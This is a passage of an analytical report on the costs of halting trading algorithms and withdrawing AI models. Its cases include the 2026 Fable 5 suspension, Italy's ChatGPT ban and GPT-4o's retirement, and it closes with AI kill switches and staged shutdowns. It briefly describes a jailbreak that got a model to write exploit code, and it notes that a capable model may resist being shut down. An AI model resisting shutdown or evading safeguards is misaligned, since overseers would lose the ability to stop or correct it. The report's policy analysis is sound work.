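However, the closure removed the floor traders and left the programs running, which is the reverse of switching off automated trading. The traders had been adding judgement to a system in which programs posted most of the quotes, updated prices and matched the orders. Their contribution might be worth much less without those programs, or more if they had time to set up a slower market. The study can't show which, because nobody tried to run the exchange with floor traders alone.

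It does count against assuming that the people who remain in a partly automated system are useless. An exchange that dismisses them because programs do nearly all the work makes normal trading slightly worse and loses staff who could have helped during a failure.

### Less time for repairs

Tokyo's engineers finished replacing the faulty part at 10 p.m. on the day of the failure. The next morning the exchange checked that the system had started normally, and trading opened on time. The market was closed overnight, so the repair didn't interrupt trading.

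US share markets now have much less time for maintenance. Their longest trading day used to run from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m., which left eight hours, but the move to 23-hour weekday trading in December 2026 leaves one. If an exchange with no usable backup has to start a ten-hour repair at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, it will be shut until 6 a.m. and miss nine hours of trading. Under the old schedule, it would have missed only two hours of early trading.

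Few people trade US shares in the middle of the night, so those extra hours are worth much less than the same number during the day. Weekends also remain free for larger repairs and rehearsals like CME's. But if a fault occurs on a weekday, the exchange now faces a harder choice between stopping the market to fix it properly and running a damaged system until Friday.

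## Estimating the cost of a withdrawal

The stops described so far caused different kinds of losses, including wider spreads, missing bond quotes, a postponed government auction and millions lost on unwanted shares. Deciding whether a stop is worthwhile requires adding up these losses in one unit, and the formula below does so in euros. The formula is original to this report, and the evidence is much stronger for some of its terms than for others.

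*C* = *V* × (*w*/2) × *T* + *M* + *D* + *P* + *R*

*C* is the total cost of a withdrawal that lasts *T* days. *V* is the value traded per day while the system is off, and *w* is how much the spread widens. The formula halves *w* because the spread is the cost of buying and then selling, and each trade is only one of the two.

| Term | What it covers | Episode that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| *V* × (*w*/2) × *T* | The extra cost of trades that still happen | Euronext's market makers locked out, May 2023 |
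| *M* | The value of trades that people gave up or delayed | Twelve European exchange failures, 2018–2024 |
| *D* | Losses in other markets and systems that relied on this one | Bond trading while Eurex was down, 2020 |
| *P* | Losses on positions that the stop leaves open | Knight Capital, 2012 |
| *R* | The cost of restarting, including failed attempts | Tokyo's lost day, 2020 |

Knight is an imperfect guide to *P* because a malfunction created its positions and the stop only revealed them. *R* can include more than one restart. Degryse and colleagues list three failures where this happened, at Euronext, the Swiss exchange and Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges. Trading resumed for less than ten minutes on average before the same fault stopped it again.

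### The spread is the small part

Suppose a market trades €10 billion a day and loses its registered market makers. During the Euronext lock-out, the spread on a €5,000 order, which FIA EPTA considers a typical size, was 1.68 basis points wider than usual. Half of that is 0.84 basis points, or 42 cents on the order. On €10 billion, that comes to €840,000 a day.

The estimate depends less on order size than one might expect. It is €0.53 million based on the widening at the best prices and €1.6 million based on the widening for €10,000 orders.

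If the stop also causes €100 million of losses in dependent markets, the total rises to €100.84 million, and more than 99% of it comes from *D*. The spread would have to widen by 200 basis points to cost as much. Even in the European exchange failures, when trading almost ceased, the average quoted spread widened by only 133 basis points.

The €100 million is an assumption. Kerssenfischer and Helmus do not put a euro figure on the damage to the bond market. They found that the average pricing error rose from 1 basis point of yield to 2.2 when Eurex was down. That increase is worth about €600 on €1 million of five-year bonds. At that rate, mispricing would add up to €100 million only after about €170 billion of trades. A loss that large in one day would more likely come from firms being unable to hedge or from financing falling through.

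### Counting trades that never happened

The first term, the measured cost of trading, can shrink while the damage grows, because *V* falls as a market freezes. In the twelve European failures, the spread in completed trades widened by 13 basis points, but only €0.5 billion was traded, so the first term comes to about €0.3 million.

€4.7 billion of the usual trading did not take place at any time on the day of the failure. The traders lost the benefit of trading, not €4.7 billion, since the would-be buyers kept their money and the would-be sellers kept their shares.

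Quoted prices give a rough estimate of the benefit lost when people chose not to trade. Trading at the best price cost about 6.5 basis points (half the quoted spread) on a normal day and 73 during the failures. Someone who would have traded at the first price but refused the second must have valued the trade somewhere in between. If those values were spread evenly across the range, the average such person lost about 33 basis points of benefit, after subtracting the normal cost of trading. On €4.7 billion, that is roughly €16 million, about fifty times the first term.

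€16 million is probably too high an estimate of the cost of abandoned trades, because some of the missing volume was trading between fast firms. But it leaves out the cost of delay to people who traded later that day.

### When the probability of harm justifies a stop

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to explain a rule that weather forecasters have long used to decide when to act on an uncertain warning. If six villagers each spend an hour chasing a wolf, they lose $60 of work altogether. If they stay home and the wolf comes, it kills three sheep worth $600 in total. Chasing the wolf is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is there exceeds 60/600, or 10%.

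The same reasoning applies to a trading program that may be about to cause harm. Stopping it costs *C* for certain. Leaving it on costs the avoidable harm multiplied by its probability. The operator should stop the program if

probability of harm > cost of stopping ÷ harm avoided.

The table applies this rule to a possible harm of €400 million.

| Situation | Calculation, in € million | Stop if the probability exceeds |
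|---|---|---|
| Only the spread widens | 0.84 ÷ 400 | 0.2% |
| Dependent markets also lose €100 million | 100.84 ÷ 400 | 25% |
| As above, but the stop comes too late to prevent half the harm | 100.84 ÷ 200 | 50% |
| As in the second row, but the harm would force the same stop anyway | 100.84 ÷ 500.84 | 20% |

In the last row, waiting risks both the harm and the cost of the stop, so there is more reason to act early. Knight gained nothing by waiting, since it had to switch its router off in the end.

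The threshold depends mainly on the dependent losses, which are also the least certain number. It would be just under 3% if those losses were €10 million and 75% if they were €300 million. An operator who doesn't know who relies on a program can't tell whether a one-in-ten chance of disaster justifies turning it off.

### How many false alarms are too many

An operator who follows this rule will often stop a program that would have done no harm, so a false alarm does not prove that the decision was bad. At a probability of exactly 25%, three stops in four are false alarms. At 0.2%, there are about 475 false alarms for each real one, and together they cost about €400 million, as much as the one real stop saves.

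The operator usually has to rely on a monitor that misses some malfunctions and imagines others. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives how good such a monitor must be. Let *b* be the fraction of days on which harm would occur, *h* the fraction of those days on which the monitor raises the alarm, and *f* the fraction of harmless days on which it does so. Let *r* be the cost of stopping divided by the loss that stopping prevents. Acting on the alarms is better than never stopping if

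*h*/*f* > *r*(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *r*)*b*).

Suppose harm threatens on one day in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of cases. If a stop costs €0.84 million, the monitor is worth obeying even if it raises a false alarm on 43% of harmless days. If a stop costs €100.84 million, the monitor is worth obeying only if it raises a false alarm on no more than about one harmless day in 370. Building a monitor that accurate may be harder than giving dependent firms another way to hedge, which would lower the cost of each false alarm.

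These calculations minimise the average loss. Someone who mainly fears a ruinous loss should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's example, harm threatens on one day in 30, and stopping costs a tenth of the loss the harm would cause. A monitor that raises false alarms on 8% of harmless days gives the lowest average loss, while one that raises them on 23% gives the best protection against a very bad month.

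People also learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the percentage of warnings people obey equals the probability threshold for issuing them, so people obey 30% of warnings if forecasters warn only above a 30% probability. If acting costs very little, this assumption raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58%. It would also raise the 25% threshold in the trading example to about 61%. But where confident warnings are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%.

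This argument applies to alerts that a person has to act on, like those that Citigroup's stand-in monitors did not act on. An automatic limit trips whether or not anyone believes the warning, but it can become less effective if staff loosen it and never tighten it again, as happened at Citigroup.

### Losses that are someone else's gain

If a faulty program sells a €20 share for €19, its owner loses €1 and the buyer gains €1, so society as a whole has lost nothing yet. Much of Knight's loss was a transfer of this kind. Society loses when the mistake uses up people's time, prevents useful trades, or bankrupts a firm that others need.

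The wider spread is also partly a transfer. Investors pay the extra €0.84 million to whoever is still quoting. Some of it covers real costs, such as the risk of holding shares for longer, and the rest is profit for the firms that kept their connection. The trades that never happened are a better measure of society's loss, because nobody receives the benefit they would have produced.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public proposals, defines social value across the whole population, not just the finances of the government or taxpayers. The definition includes distributional effects, so transfers between groups can matter even if they leave the total unchanged. For example, households' losses during the Eurex failures were largely gains for investment funds and companies. These losses and gains roughly cancel out in a total for society, but an appraisal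 should still record who lost money.

Transfers have to be subtracted from both the harm and the cost of stopping, because a regulator who subtracts them only from the harm will stop programs too rarely. Suppose three quarters of the €400 million harm would be other traders' gain, leaving a real loss of €100 million. A stop that costs society €100.84 million would then not be worth it even if the harm were certain. But if three quarters of the €100 million in dependent losses were also transfers, the probability of harm needed to justify a stop would return to about 25%.

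A trading firm deciding whether to stop its own program bears all of its trading losses, even if others gain from them, but almost none of the losses in dependent markets. It may therefore stop too readily when others rely on it, as many firms did in May 2010. It may also wait too long if the harm from continuing to trade would fall mostly on others.

### Why the same system can be cheap or expensive to stop

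**Duration.** The first term grows in proportion to time only if the spread stays equally wide. At €0.84 million a day, a year of 250 trading days costs €210 million. If new firms enter and halve the remaining increase in the spread each month, the total is only about €35 million. The other terms grow unevenly. *P* arises mostly when the stop begins, and *R* when it ends. In the Eurex failures, bond pricing errors were worst in the first hour and then eased. But Kerssenfischer and Helmus warn that a longer failure could have much broader effects, because lenders use government bond yields to price corporate bonds and bank loans.

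Some damage also takes time to appear. The Full FX's *What Happens When a Primary FX Venue Goes Offline?* describes a Bank of America study of a failure at EBS, the currency platform. The euro-dollar spread widened at once, but the dollar-yen spread took another hour to widen, so an estimate from the first hour would have missed it. The bank could not explain the difference in timing.

**Notice.** A market maker that knows a stop is coming can finish hedging first, which reduces *P*, and its customers can arrange another route to the market, which reduces *M*. Notice can also bring some of the cost forward, as the magnet effect does before a trading halt. Technical failures come without warning, so they probably cost more than a planned stop of the same length, but no episode allows a direct comparison.

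**Simultaneity.** Suppose ten identical firms share a market's trading equally. If one stops, each of the others has to trade 11% more. If five stop, each has to trade twice as much, and if nine stop, the last has to trade ten times as much. Adding up the cost of losing each firm separately would badly understate the cost of losing them together. This may be why other firms could cover for Knight but not for all of Euronext's registered market makers at once.

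The New York Stock Exchange failure of July 2015 shows how working substitutes can limit the damage from a shutdown. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016), the exchange was shut for 3 hours and 38 minutes, but $87.3 billion of its listed shares traded that day, well within the normal range, because other exchanges took over the trading. The average quoted spread still rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points around the start of the failure, and the damage was greatest in the first 75 minutes.

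The fallback was worse for small companies' stocks, where spreads rose by 51%, than for large companies' stocks, where they rose by 33%. In normal times, the New York exchange alone offered the best price for 10% to 25% of the day in the least-traded stocks, but for less than 3% of the day in the most-traded. This suggests that weak fallbacks could be found before a system is stopped by measuring how often it is the only one offering the best service.

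Trading volume usually rises in a panic, which increases *V*, and more people urgently need to hedge, which increases *D*. The effect on the spread is harder to predict. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) found in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* that fast traders take orders out of the market when those orders are most needed, even if the exchange rewards the traders for quoting. Stopping these traders at such a moment could make *w* smaller or even negative.

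That result may not hold for every crash. In the Treasury market in October 2014, fast firms kept quoting, though in smaller amounts. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) examines firms that have a written agreement with an exchange to keep quoting, and finds that their behavior depends on whether an extreme price move affects one stock or several. An operator should not assume that a firm that steadied one stock last month will steady the whole market in a crash.

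### Which way the estimate is likely to be wrong

The episodes were short, which can bias a long-term cost estimate based on them. The estimate is too high if replacements would have arrived later, and too low if customers would have left, as they did in China's index futures market after 2015.

People also expected the failures to end. A fund that can trade after lunch loses little by waiting, so the value of missing trades underestimates the cost of a stop with no known end. Losses in dependent markets probably underestimate it for the same reason. For example, the Dutch treasury could postpone its auctions by a day, but a government can't postpone borrowing indefinitely.

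Most of the stops were partial. At Euronext, some traders and rival exchanges kept working and limited the damage, which biases the estimate for a full stop downward. Snipers also kept working, and the harm they did biases it upward. If every program stopped briefly at once, the loss of quotes would probably outweigh the benefit of ending sniping, because few people are ready to quote by hand.

Interested parties supplied some of the figures. FIA EPTA had a reason to overstate the cost of its members' absence, but its figure for the best prices is lower than the one that Clapham and colleagues, who are academics, found in Frankfurt, so it does not look inflated. Exchanges have a reason to understate the cost, so relying on their own accounts of an outage would make the estimate too low.

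Nobody has observed the lasting removal of all automated trading. Estimates from brief failures probably understate the cost of the first months, because most trading floors are gone. After several years, people might have built a slower market that works reasonably well, in which case multiplying the first day's losses would overstate the cost. Nobody knows how long that rebuilding would take or how many businesses that depend on fast markets would survive it.

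## AI models that have been withdrawn from use

When trading programs stop, researchers can measure part of the cost from the bid-ask spread. AI models have no equivalent price, so the evidence comes from which other tools people used, how much work they finished and which tasks they dropped when a model became unavailable. The withdrawals since 2023 range from an 18-minute outage to a permanent retirement.

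### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the US developer Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against attack.

That Friday at 5:21 p.m. New York time, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who said the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

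The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans therefore lost access to models they were still allowed to use. Anthropic had no equivalent of Frankfurt's algorithm labels to tell its users apart.

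The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same code. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding.

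Anthropic had an obvious interest in that argument, but the argument does affect whether a withdrawal is worthwhile. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs €10 million and that attackers could use the model to do €400 million of harm. Under the rule for trading programs, the withdrawal makes sense if the chance of harm exceeds 2.5%. If attackers could do 90% of the same harm with other models, the withdrawal prevents only €40 million of it, and the threshold rises to 25%. Good substitutes therefore reduce the benefit of withdrawing a model as well as the cost.

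*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

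Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, immediately answers instead and the user gets a notice. Some users still lose the new model for part of their work.

### Why it was a mild test

The Next Web reported that developers who had been trying Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and it called the downgrade significant for programming-heavy work. But the older models were still running, and most people had been using them four days earlier.

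Suppose a programmer saves ten hours a week with the newest model and nine with the previous one. That programmer would lose one hour a week without the newest model and ten without either. The suspension could reveal only the smaller loss. After three days, few companies would have rebuilt their software or retrained their staff around Fable 5, so most also had little to undo.

The partners using Mythos 5 probably lost more per person because, by Anthropic's account, no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They went without it for at least two weeks.

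Customers had no warning that Fable 5 would be withdrawn, although Anthropic may have had some. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted government requests to pull the model voluntarily. Anthropic could not have warned customers of an order it had not yet received, but a company that knows a withdrawal is possible can at least tell customers which older model to switch to if it happens.

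### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off, the government also restricted GPT-5.6, a new model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 26 June, but only to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

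OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later, on 9 July, after a review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington and made what its chief executive called "many changes" during the talks.

GPT-5.6 was delayed rather than withdrawn. Nobody outside the preview relied on it yet, so people missed an improvement but kept the tools they had. OpenAI said that the top version, Sol, used tokens 54% more efficiently on long programming tasks. Tokens are fragments of text, and developers usually pay by the token. If the figure means 54% more work per token than the previous model at the same price, a job that used to cost $100 would cost about $65. A firm that ran one such job a day would have missed about $450 in savings over the 13 days.

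The calculation leaves out anything that only the new model could do. OpenAI complained that the restriction kept its best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. The calculation also leaves out any safety improvements from the review, which could be worth more than the cost of the delay.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted four weeks and applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept access. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

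*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave an early estimate that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. The estimate was based on software releases, which are finished versions that others can download. Releases are rare. About 2.4% of the developers published one on a given day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same developers' activity showed no clear change.

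The same two economists replaced that paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no systematic fall in experienced developers' overall output over the first four working days, although they did less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days. ChatGPT made many programming mistakes at the time, and beginners may have been spending hours on errors they could not spot.

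The loss was clearer over the whole month. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It found that the ban reduced output, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, by 6.4%, equivalent to losing about a day and a quarter over 20 working days. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more.

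The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a third of developers used it and the rest were unaffected, the users lost about 19% of their output.

The two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did more in the first four days, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they lost the most output over the month. Both could be right if beginners gained a little at first from avoiding ChatGPT's mistakes, then got stuck on problems it would have helped them solve. The measures also differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, so someone who made small changes on more days could look more productive while finishing less.

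Italians also had ways around the ban. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working, and people could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found some evidence that use of such tools rose. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether this had distorted their estimate and concluded that it made little difference.

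Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. Four weeks of lost output can't explain a gap that large, because if a company is worth 15 years of profits, a month's profit is only about 0.6% of its value. Investors didn't know when the ban would end, and part of the 9% may reflect their fear that it would last much longer or that more restrictions would follow.

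### When ChatGPT fails during trading hours

ChatGPT outages have also affected the stock market. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied US share trading during outages to find out whether investors use ChatGPT in their work. Chong describes the study's design in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours.

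Trading volume fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. The fall did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to send orders. It was larger for companies that had just published news and those owned by more institutions that trade often.

Eight outages are a small sample, and 10% is a surprisingly large effect for a product less than a year old. But other work points in the same direction. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a 2026 set of slides by Xiaoxue He, reports that private investors traded 5.6% fewer shares and made 6.3% fewer trades during ChatGPT outages. The result held after excluding days when companies or the government released important news, and a placebo test found no effect.

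Market makers may have benefited from the missing trades. Cheng and colleagues found that each trade moved prices less during an outage, as one would expect if fewer of the remaining traders knew something the market maker didn't. But prices also depend on well-informed traders to reflect news. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that prices adjusted more slowly while ChatGPT was down.

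### Ten people and four working days

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people cope without language models, which counts of code and trades don't show. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without the models for four working days. The participants, who included six students, a junior developer and a private English teacher, wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one and gave interviews afterwards.

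Some tasks took much longer than the participants expected, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some participants put tasks off until the study was over or gave up on them. One, who usually had ChatGPT correct her e-mails to her professor, decided that her English did not have to be perfect. Participants were reluctant to burden colleagues by asking for help, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

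Participants also understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt the results were more their own. All ten believed that relying on models had held back their skills, and the junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

Ten volunteers are too few for a reliable average, and the study probably understates the disruption because they knew the dates in advance and could quit. One said she would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week, because she did not think she could do one without ChatGPT. A real outage could come when an assignment is due. The participants' postponed and abandoned tasks correspond to the delayed and abandoned trades, *M*, in the trading formula.

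### Retiring GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu on the same day. Many users objected, often because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that by then only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

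Advance notice may have helped the second attempt succeed, but users had also had six months to get used to the newer models. Only a small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users still chose GPT-4o, but that was probably a large number of people.

The trading cases have no close parallel to these objections. When Knight Capital failed in 2012, a customer could buy the same share through Citadel. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at most measurable tasks, but it was a different product for someone who valued GPT-4o's style of conversation. OpenAI could not have predicted from benchmark scores that so many people would reject the replacement.

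### Removing Anthropic from US agencies

The US government has also tried to stop using Anthropic's models altogether. The company refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". In February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.

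The exception suggests that officials expected some uses to be hard to replace, even though rival models were available. A programmer can switch models in an afternoon, but an agency may need to approve a new supplier, connect the new model to secure systems and repeat its tests.

A federal judge suspended the order in March. In late June, the government cleared Mythos 5 for a group that included federal agencies, so the phase-out had not ended federal use of Anthropic's models by then. The episode therefore shows roughly how long officials thought a replacement would take, but not what completing one would cost.

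### How the AI and trading cases compare

The table sets the main AI cases beside three from trading.

| Withdrawal | Notice to users | What kept working | Who lost access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | None | Older Claude models and rivals' models | All users | 19 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Almost none | Copilot, and ChatGPT through private networks | One country | 4 weeks |
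| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | None | Search engines and rival models | All users | 18 minutes to 4 hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | About 2 weeks | OpenAI's newer models | All users | Permanent |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None | Several rival firms | One firm's customers | 2 days or more |
| Euronext's market makers, 2023 | None | Other traders and rival exchanges | One exchange's users | 80 minutes |
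| China's index futures, 2015 | Days | No close substitute | All but the smallest traders | About 16 months |

The suspension of Fable 5 most resembles Knight's failure, because in both cases people lost one provider's service and quickly switched to others that did nearly the same job. No AI withdrawal has come close to removing every capable model at once. The closest trading parallel to that would be the outages at Europe's main exchanges, when trading on the usual alternatives largely stopped too.

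Losing even one large provider could leave the others short of computing capacity. Suppose three equally large providers each use 80% of their capacity. If one stops, the other two would need 120% of theirs to serve everyone, so a sixth of all requests would go unanswered. Anthropic largely avoided this problem in June because many of its customers fell back on its older models, which could probably run on the same machines.

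Several models can also become unavailable at the same time without anyone deciding to withdraw them. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut people off from ChatGPT and other services around the world. Someone whose backup model also relied on Cloudflare could have lost both at once, as with Nasdaq's two data feeds.

The damage from a withdrawal seems to grow the longer it lasts, as it did with the trading limits in China's futures market. Italian programmers' overall output hardly changed in the first few days of the ban but was clearly lower over the month. A longer withdrawal would give people time to adapt, though. One participant in the Korean study thought colleagues would talk more if it lasted a year.

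How well people adapt when a model is withdrawn depends on skills they may be losing. Italy banned ChatGPT four months after its launch, when nearly every programmer had learned to work without it. Some of the Korean students had never done certain programming tasks without AI. They were in a similar position to Chicago's traders after most of the trading pits closed. The Italian figure of 6.4% is therefore probably too low for a country that lost all its AI models today, but it may be too high for one that lost only ChatGPT, because there are now several good replacements.

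## Planning to shut down widely used AI

A company or government withdrawing a widely used AI model faces some of the same problems as an exchange that has to close. Other people's systems rely on the model, the obvious substitutes may fail at the same time, and users lose much less if they know when the shutdown will begin and end. Evidence from trading is a reasonable guide to these problems, but a weaker one to carrying out the shutdown itself.

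An exchange is one organisation with one rulebook. When it closes, trading in its order book ends, and its records normally show which orders went through. For at least a few hours, a closed market is in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a system stopped without it doing further harm.

A general AI model does many jobs at once for many companies in many countries. It may be writing software for one customer and assigning ambulances for another, on computers that belong to several cloud providers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no single switch turns it all off. Nobody holds a common record of what the model was doing, and the safe state differs from job to job. Stopping the model would only delay the letters it was drafting, but it would endanger patients who need ambulances.

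A capable model may also react to being shut down, which none of the trading programs in these episodes did. The trading lessons therefore apply best when a model is faulty or a government has ordered it shut down, and least when the model resists.

### Can finance switch off its AI?

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, called for a kill switch for a hypothetical AI that a government had put in charge of regulating banks. A typical rich country has a financial crisis only once every 43 years, so the AI would have few examples to learn from and might respond unpredictably to its first one. Officials would need to be able to disconnect it and act without its advice. In this case, a single body would control the switch, and the regulator's own staff would take over from the AI.

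By December 2025, Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, was warning that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off". In his slides for a conference talk, *AI and financial stability* (2025), he argued that other systems depend on AI to function, that AIs at different institutions interact, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents.

The two positions are compatible, because the first concerns a government's own AI and the second concerns AI spread across the financial system. The later argument begins in the 2019 paper, where Daníelsson and colleagues wrote that the longer an AI does a job successfully, the less people understand the job. If officials can no longer do the work themselves, being able to switch the AI off is of little use.

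*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes how private firms could become this dependent. A firm gives an AI simple tasks, sees it do them well, and moves it on to harder ones. The firm may promise to keep a person in charge, but it will struggle to do so if its rivals save money by removing theirs. Most firms also can't afford to build their own models, so they buy from a few suppliers.

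This argument is based on incentives and doesn't measure how dependent firms are now. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a calmer picture of trading in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

Breeden also asked, as a question for research, whether markets need a new guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to see what makes AI traders move as a herd, and these could also test remedies.

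A few months earlier, in February, some members of the AI Consortium had given the example of a kill switch that turns off an AI system but also impedes payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The Bank runs the consortium with the Financial Conduct Authority as a forum for banks, technology companies and academics.

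Breeden's guardrail would stop trading, which exchanges know how to stop and restart. Payments are much harder to pause. If share trading stops at 11 a.m., most investors can wait until the afternoon, but if payments stop, shops can't take cards and some people don't get their wages. A circuit breaker for AI trading could therefore work well, while shutting down a model that also handles payments could do great damage. Banks need a way to remove the model from the payment process without stopping payments.

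### Finding out who depends on the model

Usage figures can fail to show a dependence, as trading volumes did for Spanish bonds and the Eurex futures. A useful map of dependence on an AI model would list each job the model does, how soon harm would begin if it stopped, and what would replace it. It would also show whether the replacement relies on the same model, cloud provider or data.

Daníelsson suggests that financial authorities keep much of this information. They would track which models firms use, where the models run, what they do, major updates to them, and signs that many firms rely on the same supplier. Daníelsson and Uthemann would pay particular attention to the departments that manage banks' cash, because similar AIs there could make many banks pull back their money at once.

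The map would go out of date quickly. Consortium members told the Bank of England that suppliers often change their models at short notice, and that the banks using them have limited control over this. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, a survey that members ran among their professional contacts suggested that financial firms have few alternatives for models and computing power. More firms used models as an outside service than ran the models themselves.

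Sharing a model makes simultaneous failures more likely, even if the shared model is as reliable as the separate models it replaces. Suppose ten banks each use a different model, and each model fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that five or more banks lose their models on a given day is about one in 40 million. If all ten use one model that fails just as often, the chance that they all lose it on a given day is one in 100. The average number of failures per bank is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined each bank separately would see no difference.

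Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop a mathematical theory on this point in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in a personal capacity. In their model, adding more AI agents does not reduce the risk of a shared fault, and monitoring can't remove the irreversible part of the harm. They conclude that authorities should limit reliance on any single AI model before problems occur.

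Part of that conclusion follows from the assumption that no reviewer can catch an irreversible action in time. The assumption fits some uses better than others. A bank that can hold a suspicious payment for an hour has a chance to catch it, so monitoring is more useful there than the theory implies.

Questionnaires will also miss dependencies that respondents don't know about. An operator could find some of these by switching the model off for one willing customer for an hour and watching what breaks.

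### Stopping in stages

Shutting down part of a system is usually less disruptive than shutting down all of it, if the operator can identify the right part. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it could not tell which users were foreign. Operators have to build staged controls before an emergency.

Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, one AI agent or a customer's whole account. It does this by blocking the credentials the agent needs, such as the keys to other systems. A firm with this kind of control can shut an agent out of the firm's systems without waiting for the model's developer. ESMA likewise expects trading firms that rent their algorithms to be able to stop them without waiting for the provider.

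Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out a broader scale for emergencies in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

| Class | What the response shuts down | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | A company's own kill switch; isolating one system |
| 1 | Parts of the infrastructure that AI runs on | Groups of data centres; sections of a network; robots |
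| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Electric power; factories |

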